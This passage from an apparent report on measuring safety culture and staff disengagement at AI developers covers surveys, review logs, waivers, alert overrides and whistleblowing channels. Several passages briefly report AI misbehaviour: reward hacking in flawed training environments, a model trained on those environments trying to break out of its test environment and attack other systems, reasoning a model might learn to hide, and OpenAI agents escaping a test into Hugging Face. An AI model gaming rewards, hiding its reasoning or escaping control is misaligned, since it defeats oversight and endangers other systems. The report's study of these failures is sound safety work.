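Incident reporting had been among the highest-scoring survey dimensions in both countries, and nearly all interviewees said they would be comfortable reporting a problem, but most had only ever reported suspected phishing, by pressing a button in their email program. They were unsure what else was worth reporting or how to report it, and they often didn't know what happened after they told a line manager. The survey had measured their willingness to do something they had hardly ever done. An AI developer could easily get the same result from an item such as "I would report a fault in an evaluation". It would learn more by asking people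 what they last reported, when, and what came of it.

Interviewees also described conditions that the scores could not measure. Staff in Country 2 were told not to trust links in emails, but colleagues elsewhere in DNV, including senior managers, kept sending such links. People in both countries said that deadlines and customer demands made it hard to put security first. Those in Country 1 worried about external workers, who often used their own computers and got less training.

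Those external workers made up 56% of survey respondents in Country 1, but none of them responded to an invitation to be interviewed, so the interviews missed the group that concerned colleagues most. AI developers also depend on outside workers. A survey of Anthropic's employees, for example, would not have reached the contractors who used its platforms that ran without bioweapon filters.

The pilot also shows the risk of dividing survey results into many small groups. In Country 1, Bach and colleagues compared staff by seven characteristics on nine dimensions, 63 comparisons in all. At the usual 5% threshold, about three would look significant by chance, and the pilot found ten. Four of the ten involved a group of just five people, who did not know whether they had joined DNV through a merger. A company that compares forty teams on every item will find some worrying results even if nothing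 is wrong.

### Who answers, and what they are willing to say

Response rates in the pilot were 67% in Country 1 and 30% in Country 2. Bach and colleagues suspect that people who care about cybersecurity were more likely to answer, which would have pushed the scores up. The error could be large. If the 30% who answered averaged 4.5 and the other 70% would have averaged 3, the true average would be 3.45.

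A survey about disengagement may miss the people the company most needs to hear from, because someone who has stopped bothering with transcript notes may not bother with a questionnaire about them either. But a falling response rate can have other causes, so it isn't by itself a reliable early sign of disengagement. In the DNV pilot, the invitation contained a link, and some staff in Country 2 followed a security rule and reported it as a phishing attempt instead of answering.

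People also hold back when they fear that someone could identify them. The DNV survey was anonymous, and Bach and colleagues analysed only combined results, but it asked for details such as age, gender, length of service and type of contract. Among the 34 respondents in Country 2, only one was a temporary employee and only one had been at DNV for less than a year. Anyone with the raw file and a staff list could probably have put a name to some of the answers. On an evaluation team of five, job title alone may be enough, which is why companies set a minimum group size for reporting results. But how openly staff answer depends on whether they believe they are anonymous. The DNV invitations were copied to each country's senior representative, which was meant as encouragement but may have made some people more careful about what they wrote.

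Even people who feel safe tend to describe themselves favourably. Asking about the team or its lead reduces this bias a little, since respondents don't have to admit their own faults. The bias gets worse when something depends on the score. If a lead's bonus rises with the team's safety climate score, for example, the team will soon learn to give favourable answers.

A flattering answer can also be sincere. If the NASA engineers whom Vaughan studied had been surveyed in 1985, they could have said in good faith that their team followed its procedures and did not cut corners. People judge their team by what they have come to see as normal, so scores can stay level while standards fall. Items about specific acts, such as "We read every transcript that the procedure requires", leave less room for a shifting standard than general items such as "We take evaluations seriously".

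Changes in who is on the team can move a score even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose Ruth's team answers 4, 4, 4, 2 and 2 in the spring, an average of 3.2. By autumn the two people who gave a 2 have left, and two new hires, who have yet to go through a release, each answer 5. The average is now 4.4, and a manager might wrongly credit the new training course, although the three people who stayed gave the same answers as before. A company can avoid this by comparing only the people who answered both times, but it then has to link their answers, for example with a code that each person makes up, which makes the survey feel less anonymous. A cruder method that protects anonymity better is to publish, next to each score, how many of the team have joined or left since the last survey.

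### What exists for AI developers

No frontier AI company appears to have published results from a survey of its staff on safety climate. Some may run one internally, and European rules give them a reason to. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by working groups under Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and others, sets out how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Measure 8.3 commits companies that sign the code to promoting a healthy risk culture, and lists seven example indicators of one. One indicator is that anonymous surveys find staff comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks, aware of the channels for doing so, and familiar with the company's safety framework.

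The survey is an example, not a requirement, and the code itself is also optional. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may show compliance with the Act by other means, and the European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Measure 8.3 sets no minimum response rate and does not specify who should run the survey or which questions to include, so a company could satisfy the wording with a favourable average from a third of its staff.

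The survey example also covers only whether people would speak up and whether they understand the rules. It omits whether they have time to follow those rules or think their lead wants them to. Ruth could be comfortable raising concerns, know where to send them, understand the framework, and still have stopped reading transcripts. Another indicator on the list is that staff use the internal reporting channels and the company acts on their reports. Checking that alongside the survey would have exposed the gap that Bach and colleagues found at DNV, where people were happy to report problems but rarely did.

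Companies' own safety frameworks have little on the subject. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against practices from other high-risk industries, and eight got 10% or less for risk culture. xAI got 50%, in part because its framework mentions that it may survey employees about how they expect AI to develop. Such a survey could help xAI anticipate dangerous abilities, but it wouldn't show whether anyone is skipping evaluations. NVIDIA got the highest score, 75%, partly for interviewing its engineering teams about early warning signs of risk. These interviews are closer to what a company would need, though as the paper describes them, they concern risks from the technology and not how staff carry out their safety work. The scores reflect only what companies have written down, so a developer would get no credit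 for an excellent internal survey that it never mentions.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, includes a survey that the companies fill in themselves, so it is not a survey of staff. Five companies completed it for the July 2026 edition: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. Sixteen of its 34 questions are about whistleblowing, such as which forms of retaliation the company's policy forbids and whether staff can report anonymously. The answers describe policy, which may be quite different from what staff experience. For example, the index's reviewers found Meta's whistleblowing policy to be of reasonable quality, but judged that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. An employee deciding whether to raise a concern will probably give more weight to how the company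 treated the last person who raised one than to its written policy.

In 2026 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that campaigns for better protection of AI workers, opened an anonymous survey for employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft AI. AIWI developed the survey with Coventry University. The core part takes about five minutes, and an optional extension takes another ten. The questions cover what concerns employees could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how their companies evaluate concerns, and which channels exist for raising them. AIWI plans to publish a report, but no results appear to be public yet.

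AIWI runs its anonymous survey on the open internet and uses four checks to keep outsiders from posing as insiders. It recruits people through routes that give some indication of who they are. It asks seemingly trivial questions that only someone who works at these companies should be able to answer. It watches for odd patterns in how people move through the form, and afterwards it removes sets of answers that contradict each other. These checks should stop casual impostors. They would be less effective against a recent former employee, who would know the answers to the trivial questions, or against a real employee who responds twice, since AIWI does not record IP addresses or use cookies.

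AIWI's privacy assurances are also hard to reconcile, since it promises "no metadata collection" but says on the same page that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. AIWI may mean that it records timing and navigation but nothing that identifies a device. Still, engineers at AI companies are likely to notice the discrepancy, and it could deter anyone already nervous about answering.

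AIWI's results will need careful reading when they come. People with a grievance have more reason than others to take part, but AIWI does not rank companies, so respondents gain nothing by making their employer look good. All the questions are optional, including the one about where people work, so AIWI may be unable to calculate a response rate for any one company. It could still find out which barriers to speaking up insiders mention most often. It could not score a particular team at a company or show that the team's answers have changed since last year. A developer would have to survey its own staff repeatedly to do that.

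## Traces in everyday work: reviews, waivers and approvals

A developer can also look for changes in records it already keeps. At Ruth's company, software logs when she opens a transcript, who approves each change to the code and which alerts the on-call staff close. Staff create these records just by doing their work, so the records cover people who would ignore a survey, and they go back to before anyone was worried. However, they don't show whether someone was paying attention. A log can show that Ruth had a transcript open for four minutes, but she may have spent that time on the phone.

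Most of the evidence on such records comes from outside AI developers, mainly from hospitals and one business software company. Anthropic has published figures on how people supervise its coding agent and described two searches for problems in its own systems.

### Faster reviews and silent approvals

Programmers usually propose a change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague can comment on, reject or approve. Reviewers who lose interest will probably spend less time on each pull request and approve more of them without comment.

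Reading time is hard to measure, because the software records when a reviewer opened a change and when she approved it, not how long she read. A real fall in reading time can be harmless if the changes have become smaller or the reviewer knows the code better. A reviewer who approves 2,000 lines after 40 seconds may have already gone through them with the author that morning. Comments are easier to count, but a good change may not need any.

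*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized business-software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year by using AI. The researchers obtained records of 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, along with logs of who used the company's AI tools and how much. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

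The number of pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at around 50%. Automated AI review grew from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

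The fall from 39% to 21% is poor evidence that reviewers had disengaged. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, and roughly doubled the number approved without comment. Reviewers were therefore putting in about as much visible effort as before, but on much more code. The unread code may be just as risky as if reviewers had stopped caring, but the company would need more reviewers or fewer changes rather than more motivated staff.

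Part of the fall also came from company policy, because late in the study the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. Reviewers do not seem to have approved AI-written code without scrutiny. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review and drew about 9% more human comments after the June 2025 announcement.

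Anyone repeating this analysis needs to exclude automated activity first. Automated accounts produced about 38% of the review entries at the company, and review bots wrote about half of all comments. A manager who counted every comment could have reported that review was more active than ever.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most AI-assisted pull requests in open-source projects were closed without an explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code got these requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. The pattern was reversed for code that people wrote without AI. Reviewers may have been careless, or these contributors may have been taking on small tasks that needed little checking. The paper leaves the kinds of task involved to future research.

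### Counting waivers

A waiver is a recorded decision to skip, shorten or postpone a required safety step. More waivers may mean a team has begun to treat exceptions as routine, as NASA did when it waived its launch constraint for one flight after another. But waivers also become more common when a new rule doesn't suit the work, when a testing tool breaks, or when people who used to skip the step without telling anyone start asking permission.

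Before looking for a cause, a company should check that the rise is more than chance. The usual method is the control chart, which Walter Shewhart devised in 1924 at Western Electric, a maker of telephone equipment, to tell ordinary variation in a factory's output from a change worth investigating. For a proportion, such as the share of reviews that someone waived in a month, the chart has an upper limit of

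p + 3√(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the normal waiver rate and n is the number of reviews due that month. The square root is the standard deviation, which is how much the monthly share typically varies by chance. The limit is three standard deviations above normal, so a month rarely exceeds it unless something has changed.

Suppose the normal rate is 5%. A department with 400 reviews a month has a standard deviation of √(0.05 × 0.95/400), or about 1.1%, which puts its limit at 8.3%. For Ruth's team, with 20 reviews a month, the standard deviation is 4.9% and the limit 19.6%.

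| | Department with 400 reviews a month | Team with 20 reviews a month |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit | 8.3% | 19.6% |
| Waivers needed to exceed it | 34 | 4 |
| Chance of exceeding it in a month if the rate is still 5% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| Chance of exceeding it in a month if the rate has doubled to 10% | 86% | 13% |

If the rate doubles to 10%, the department will most likely know within a month. Ruth's team would typically go from one waiver a month to two, which is well within its limit. Even if the team added up several months, a 10% rate would reach the limit only after about 171 reviews, which would take more than eight months. Combining small teams gives an answer sooner, but the careful teams' figures can then hide those of a careless one. For a team this small, a manager will learn more from reading the waivers than from tracking their number.

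The formula also assumes that each waiver is a separate event. If the transcript viewer breaks during a launch week and Ruth files six waivers because of it, the team will exceed its limit over a single problem.

If the company recalculates the normal rate, p, every quarter from the previous year's waivers, a slow rise in waivers will also raise the limit, and the chart may never show anything unusual. It is safer to take p from a period when somebody had checked that practice was sound, and to change it only for a stated reason.

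A sudden fall in waivers also deserves attention. The department's lower limit, three standard deviations below its normal rate, is 1.7%, so a month with six or fewer waivers falls below it. A count that low could mean that the work has become easier, or that people are skipping steps without asking, which they have more reason to do if managers reward low counts. The chart can't detect such a fall in Ruth's team, because even at the normal rate the team would have no waivers in 36% of months.

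### Fixes and evaluations that come late

After an incident or an audit, a company usually draws up a list of corrective actions, each with an owner and a due date. If more of them become overdue, staff may have lost interest in fixing problems after the initial concern has passed. But the list may also have grown faster than the staff available to work on it, the owner may have left, or a rebuilt system may have made the fix unnecessary without anyone closing the ticket. The company should keep a record of the original due dates, because otherwise a team can avoid appearing late by moving its deadlines.

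If a team repairs product bugs on time and only its safety fixes are late, a general shortage of time is an unlikely explanation. But the engineers may be following their manager's ranking of the work, so the pattern doesn't show whose priorities are responsible.

For evaluations, it is useful to compare the date the result was ready with the date of the decision it was meant to inform. An evaluation that finishes two days after a release cannot have affected the release. If late results become more common, staff may have come to regard the test as paperwork. But evaluators may have told the decision-makers their results in a meeting and written the report afterwards, or executives may have brought the release forward. A result can also appear to be on time but come too late to affect the decision, if executives had in effect made up their minds weeks before the formal sign-off.

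Some evaluations are never overdue because nobody has tied them to a decision. According to The Next Web, Anthropic disclosed in August that it had an internal model somewhat more capable than its Mythos 5, that it had no plans to release this model, and that the model had not been through the full set of pre-release tests. With no public release planned, the tests were not overdue. But if staff were using the model in their work, the relevant deadline was the decision to let them use it.

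No AI developer appears to publish how often its corrective actions or evaluations are late.

### Alerts that people dismiss

Hospitals have studied dismissed alerts for decades. When a doctor prescribes a drug by computer, the software may warn of an allergy or an interaction with another drug, and the doctor can override the warning. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), Heleen van der Sijs, Jos Aarts and colleagues reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of safety alerts.

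Many of those overrides were probably right. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Karen Nanji, Sarah Slight and colleagues, 2014) covers 157,483 alerts in outpatient care. Clinicians overrode 52.6% of them, and when the researchers checked a sample, they judged 53% of the overrides appropriate. The figure was 92% for allergy warnings but only 12% for warnings related to kidney function. Because appropriateness varies so much by type of alert, a hospital's overall override rate is a poor measure of how careful its doctors are.

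In *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System* (2017), Jessica Ancker, Alison Edwards and colleagues studied why 112 primary care clinicians dismissed alerts. Each additional reminder during a patient's visit made clinicians about 30% less likely to accept one. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats. But the researchers found no sign that clinicians gradually tired of a newly introduced alert, or that workload by itself made a difference. This suggests that the alerts were a large part of the problem, since a repeated reminder seldom gives a doctor new information.

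An AI developer whose staff close more alerts without investigating them should therefore break these closures down by type of alert, remove duplicates, and have someone independent re-examine a sample. Anthropic found that some of its reviewers had wrongly dismissed flags on training environments. It has not published how many dismissals it checked or what share were wrong, so outsiders cannot compare its reviewers with the doctors Nanji studied.

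Counting uninvestigated alerts would also have missed the 27 June alert at OpenAI, because the responders investigated it and then let the run continue. To catch a case like that, a company has to review what staff concluded as well as whether they investigated.

### What staff do when an auditor is watching

Companies can also send someone to watch the work or read the files, but people behave differently when they know they are being checked. Jocelyn Srigley, Colin Furness and colleagues measured this at a Canadian hospital in *Quantification of the Hawthorne Effect in Hand Hygiene Compliance Monitoring Using an Electronic Monitoring System* (2014). For eight months, sensors in two units recorded every use of the soap and hand-rub dispensers and tracked the hospital's hand-hygiene auditors. Staff used dispensers within sight of an auditor 3.75 times an hour, and those out of sight at the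 same moment 1.48 times. The rate was 1.50 in the few minutes before an auditor arrived, so the auditors had not just chosen busy spots.

In *Quantifying the Hawthorne Effect in Hand Hygiene Compliance* (2015), Stefan Hagel, Jana Reischke and colleagues report a similar gap in an intensive care unit. Electronic dispensers recorded 21 uses an hour while an observer was present and 8 an hour during the rest of the same shifts.

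If Ruth's company announces that an auditor will read July's transcript notes, July's notes will probably be good. The company should compare them with notes from months that nobody expected to be audited. A large gap would show that the team knows the procedure and has the tools to follow it, which rules out two of the innocent explanations for missing notes. Lack of time would still be a possible explanation, since people can put off other work for a month to please an auditor.

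The timestamps in electronic records can help distinguish tiredness from indifference. In *The Impact of Time at Work and Time Off From Work on Rule Compliance* (2015), Hengchen Dai, Katherine Milkman and colleagues used data on 4,157 hospital caregivers and 13.7 million hand-washing opportunities. Compliance fell by an average of 8.7 percentage points over a typical 12-hour shift and was higher after longer breaks between shifts. If on-call engineers at an AI developer close alerts carelessly at the end of a long night and carefully after a weekend off, tiredness is a better explanation than indifference. How far an employer may use its logs this way depends on the law.

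### Letting AI agents run without asking

Approving an AI agent's actions has become one of the most common checks programmers perform. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks users to approve each action, but they can let it proceed without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that this figure was over 40% by 750 sessions.

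Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so the preceding finding may not show the complacency Parasuraman and Manzey described, although it looks that way on its own. People with about 10 sessions interrupted in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with about 9% for more experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something went wrong.

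The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, by contrast, points out that experienced users do not intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the numbers, since 9% is nearly twice 5% but still leaves 91% of turns uninterrupted. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to give the agent missing technical context or correct it, and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption shows that somebody was paying attention, but their concern may have been the product rather than safety.

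The comparison may partly reflect differences between users. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more relaxed about approvals from the start. A company would need to follow the same people over time to find out whether its own engineers have relaxed.

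Anthropic reports that among its own staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The fall is expected because a more capable agent needs less correction, but less attentive staff would also intervene less, and an average over all sessions can't separate the two explanations. Data on how often staff intervened in sessions where the agent went wrong would help to distinguish them.

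Human involvement also depends on how complex the work is. Among customers who build on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. A team that moves from small fixes to ambitious projects could therefore record less human involvement even if its members are as careful as before.

### When AI writes most of the code

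All these comparisons need a baseline, and AI is quickly making the old baselines useless. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. The Next Web says Claude writes a large majority of the code that Anthropic merges into production.

In leading open-source AI projects, Bodkin and colleagues found that output rose while human review comments per line fell, and that the rate was far lower still for accounts that run fleets of automated agents. They interpret this as declining attention to review. That may be right, but the increase in code would have lowered the rate even if reviewers had worked as hard as before. For example, if a reviewer wrote one comment for every 200 lines of new code in 2024, and AI then tripled the amount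 of code while she wrote the same number of comments, her rate would fall to one in 600.

The work has also moved away from reading code. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote that human researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to take real ownership of model-driven work, and that he barely looks at raw code any more. Only the loss of will would be disengagement, but a log of who opened which file looks the same whether staff have lost the will or the ability. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, said that staff have no real choice but to use a second copy of the model to read the first one's output.

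AI can also produce records that look as if a person wrote them. Ruth could file agent-drafted transcript notes under her own name. He et al. identified bots by their account names, patterns of activity and repetitive text. These methods would probably miss a well-written AI comment that a person had pasted in.

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing what people understand instead of counting what they do. In a comprehension audit, an independent auditor picks a piece of research or engineering and asks the people responsible to explain, at short notice and without help from AI, how it works, why they designed it that way, how it fails and what the results were. Together they must cover every important part, though no one person has to know it all. If they fail, the company pauses any release that depends on the work until they fix the gap.

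The method can find a widespread problem with few audits. If a quarter of all projects would fail, 17 audits chosen at random have a 99% chance of catching at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. The proposal is new, and no frontier developer appears to have tried it. The result of an audit would not depend on how many lines the AI had written. However, a failed audit would not show whether the engineers had stopped caring or had never had time to learn the system, and it would show a decline only if the company had audited comparable work before.

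### Steps that nobody assigned

When a step is assigned to nobody, skipping it leaves no record. While Anthropic's bioweapon filters and their logging were off on its human feedback platforms, there were no alerts for staff to dismiss and no overdue reviews, and nobody would have filed a waiver for a check they didn't know was missing. The measures described so far would have shown no problem on those platforms for eleven months.

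According to The Next Web, Anthropic later had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything people had typed in about 133 million exchanges from that period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the others came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to draw out harmful answers. Staff read the 62, along with 30 transcripts from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that other undiscovered gaps of this kind were now more likely.

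Those deliberate attempts should have set off the filters, but nobody received an alert. If someone had sent a known test request through each platform every week and checked that an alert came back, they would have noticed the gap almost at once. This only works for platforms the company has listed, so it first has to identify every place where its models run and decide which safeguards each one needs.

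Auditors can also examine the work directly, as Anthropic did with its training environments in April 2026. It already had automated reviews of every environment before and during training, so a count of completed reviews might have looked reassuring. But the company had found that some training runs accidentally included the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Anthropic tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its reasoning. Staff traced the error to several misconfigurations and found other faults along the way, which helped persuade the company to freeze changes and check everything.

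During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems that included broken tasks, misconfigurations and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. To see how much such flaws matter, its researchers later trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. Anthropic's production models did not misbehave to the same degree.

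An audit like this measures the quality of the work, not the effort behind it. Given Anthropic's backlog that spring, a high rate of flaws was likely even if staff were diligent. Repeating the audit would show whether the rate is rising or falling, and a random sample would make another month-long freeze unnecessary. If 10% of environments are flawed, a sample of 100 would usually give an estimate within about six percentage points of the true rate. If the auditors included environments whose flags a reviewer had dismissed, they could also learn how often the dismissals were wrong and whether the reviewers had missed obvious faults or subtle ones.

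## Reports, silence and resignations as signals

Work records cover the steps a company has asked for. A company usually learns about a badly designed test or an unrealistic schedule only when somebody mentions it, so it also has reason to track how many concerns its staff raise and who resigns. Companies can easily misread both, even though they are simple to count. Most of the research comes from hospitals and other ordinary workplaces. The evidence from AI developers consists of published policies, press reports and departing employees' public statements.

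### Why more reports can be good news

*Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) compared drug errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals, where a larger team was studying such errors. Edmondson expected the better-led units to have fewer. For six months, trained investigators counted errors using patients' charts and what nurses and pharmacists told them. Edmondson separately surveyed staff about their unit and its nurse manager.

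Contrary to what Edmondson expected, units that rated their managers more highly had more detected errors. Rates ranged from about 2 to about 24 errors per 1,000 patient-days (a patient-day is one patient in hospital for one day). Edmondson suspected that staff in the well-led units were more willing to talk about their mistakes. An interviewer who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results then studied the units and ranked them by openness. His ranking closely matched their ranking by detected errors.

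Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* describes a nurse in a punitive unit who said she was left feeling like a naughty two-year-old after she made a mistake. In more open units, managers often discussed their own mistakes with staff. These units were in the same hospital, so an AI developer that counts reports only for the whole company could miss a team that has stopped reporting.

Eight units is a small sample, and better-run units do not always report more errors. In *The impact of safety organizing, trusted leadership, and care pathways*, Vogus and Sutcliffe (2007) surveyed nurses and their managers and linked the answers to reported medication errors. Units where nurses watched for errors and discussed them had fewer reported errors, especially if the nurses also trusted their manager. Trust should make people more willing to report, so the lower counts in those units probably reflect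 fewer actual errors.

Both results fit a simple relationship:

reports = problems × share of problems that someone reports

Suppose Ruth's company had 40 problems in the spring and received 10 reports, then received 20 reports in the autumn. The rise could mean that problems doubled to 80 and staff still reported a quarter of them. It could also mean that there were still 40 problems and staff reported half of them, which would be good news. The situation can be worse than either when the count stays steady. If there were 80 problems in the autumn and staff reported only one in eight, the company would again receive 10 reports and would not notice that problems had doubled.

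The company can use an independent source to estimate the share of problems that staff report. If auditors find 12 faults in evaluations that staff had been using, and staff had already reported 3 of them, that suggests a share of 25%, so 20 reports would point to about 80 problems. But with only 12 faults, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 57%, which means anything from 35 problems to more than 350. The method also assumes that the faults auditors find are about as easy for staff to notice as the rest.

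### Figures that help to explain the count

The severity of reported problems is often the most useful detail. Serious failures are hard to hide, so the number reported depends less on staff's willingness to report. If Ruth's company goes from 18 minor reports and 2 serious ones to 6 minor and 2 serious, staff have probably stopped reporting some minor problems. If reports increase because trust is growing, most of the additional ones should be minor. The comparison works only if the company rates severity by the same standard throughout, because a manager who wants fewer serious problems on record can rate a serious one as minor.

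The share of reporters who give their names can indicate how much staff fear the consequences of reporting. If anonymous reports rise while named ones fall, people may have become more afraid. But if named reports hold steady, the company may simply have advertised its hotline, and people who used to say nothing are now using it.

The time managers take to reply to a report measures the company's behaviour rather than the staff's, and it can change before staff give up. It is easy to miscalculate. If managers answer six reports within a week and never answer four others, the average reply time looks excellent because it leaves out those four. The company should also count unanswered reports, and record what it decided as well as when it replied.

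Another signal is whether people who have reported once report again. The return rate means little by itself, since someone who doesn't report again may have had nothing more to report. It is more informative to compare people whose first report led to a change with people whose first report led to nothing. If 12 of 20 people in the first group report something else within a year, but only 3 of 20 in the second group do, the second group has probably learned not to bother. To make this comparison with anonymous reports, the company would need a system that gives each person a lasting code.

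These figures are reasonable inferences from how reporting works, but no AI developer appears to publish them, and nobody seems to have tested them at one.

### Fear and futility

Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued in *Organizational Silence* (2000) that staff can keep quiet because they have come to share the beliefs that speaking up about problems is dangerous and that it isn't worth the effort. They traced both beliefs partly to managers who dislike bad news and assume they know best.

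Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin then interviewed 40 employees for a study published in 2003, and 34 remembered keeping quiet with a boss about something important. A quarter of the 40 mentioned futility as a reason, nearly as many mentioned punishment, and somewhat more worried about what people would think of them. James Detert, Ethan Burris and David Harrison reported in *Debunking Four Myths About Employee Silence* (2010) that futility was a more common reason than fear. Detert and Linda Treviño interviewed staff at a high-technology company and found that leaders several levels up also influenced whether people thought speaking up was safe or worthwhile. A good team lead may therefore not be able to make up for a dismissive executive.

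Staff report less when they fear the consequences or think reporting is useless, but the two beliefs call for different remedies. A frightened engineer may use an anonymous hotline, though she will avoid reports that only she could have written. An engineer who expects nothing to happen has no more reason to use the hotline than to email her manager. She needs to see a report lead to action, or at least get a proper explanation of why it didn't.

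People who stay silent because they think speaking up is futile are also more likely to disengage than people who stay silent out of fear. If Ruth is afraid, she may still read all fifty transcripts and quietly fix whatever she can, but if she believes nobody acts on what she finds, she has less reason to look for faults. This is an inference, since the studies of silence did not measure how carefully people did their safety work.

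### The warnings that OpenAI's executives turned down

In September 2026 the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives months before the company's models broke into Hugging Face. According to the text carried by the Indian newspaper DT Next, they wrote in emails that the Times saw that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that testing had to move fast to meet release dates, and the employees say no additional security measures followed.

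OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company was committed to safety and took any security report or concern seriously. He pointed to its internal channels for safety issues, said it had slowed some AI development, and acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security. He did not dispute the contents of the emails in the published reply. The Times disclosed in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

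Executives did reply to the employees, although OpenAI "ignored" them according to the headline. A company that tracked only reply time might have counted this exchange as a success. A tally of hotline reports would probably have missed the employees too, because they went straight to executives.

Fear does not seem to have kept these two quiet, since they wrote to top executives under their own names. The answer they got is more likely to make staff feel that speaking up is futile, because it gave the schedule as the reason and offered no evidence that the monitoring was adequate. Even so, people at OpenAI seem to have kept trying. Two employees told the Times that workers had raised concerns about testing for months and had asked about weaknesses in software that the company used to manage day-to-day safety. They said managers had dismissed these questions or acted on them too slowly. Staff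 who keep raising concerns have not withdrawn from safety practice, but repeated dismissals give them a reason to do so.

The two warnings look prescient because OpenAI's agents later escaped during a test and the company then extended its monitoring. But journalists look for warnings after something has gone wrong. If OpenAI's executives received fifty similar emails that spring, each about a different weakness, these two were harder to pick out than it now seems. Nobody outside the company knows how many such emails they received. Even without hindsight, though, the executives could have checked how much of the testing anyone was monitoring.

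Outsiders also had trouble reporting security problems. In July, the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into the company's systems. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote in a shared channel that it was "pretty sad" the researchers had gone to such lengths, though he later apologised and the company paid them $6,500. In September, a report from the Objective-See Foundation about access to users' chat logs stalled in the official programme until one of the foundation's analysts contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly. If employees see that a serious report needs personal contacts to get attention, they may conclude that the formal channel is useless.

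However, the day before the Times published its account, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of security concerns its own researchers had raised. An employee deciding whether to speak up in October had a recent example of a concern that stopped a launch.

### The channels that produce the numbers

OpenAI (2026) says its Raising Concerns Policy lets employees raise issues with their manager, human resources, or the compliance or legal team. Since April 2024 they have also had a 24-hour anonymous Integrity Line. The policy forbids retaliation and confirms that employees may go to government agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI still prohibits disclosure of trade secrets except where the law protects the disclosure.

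Compliance, legal, employee relations and security staff handle reports of possible legal or policy violations, and some issues may go to the board's audit committee. This makes sense for harassment or fraud. But if an employee reports that a sabotage test is too easy for the model to pass, someone who knows how to evaluate models has to judge whether the employee is right. Using an easy test also might not violate any law or policy.

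The California Legislature's *SB 53*, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to give "covered employees" a reasonable way to report anonymously within the company. To use it, an employee must believe in good faith that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the act. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model evading its developer's control.

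Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53 Creating New Requirements for Developers* explains which companies this covers. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

Developers must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), officers and directors must receive summaries each quarter. The statute's wording is stronger because it requires the company to share the disclosures and responses themselves. A summary could reduce a detailed warning about monitoring to "one concern, closed". Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* notes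 an exception for an officer or director accused in the report of wrongdoing.

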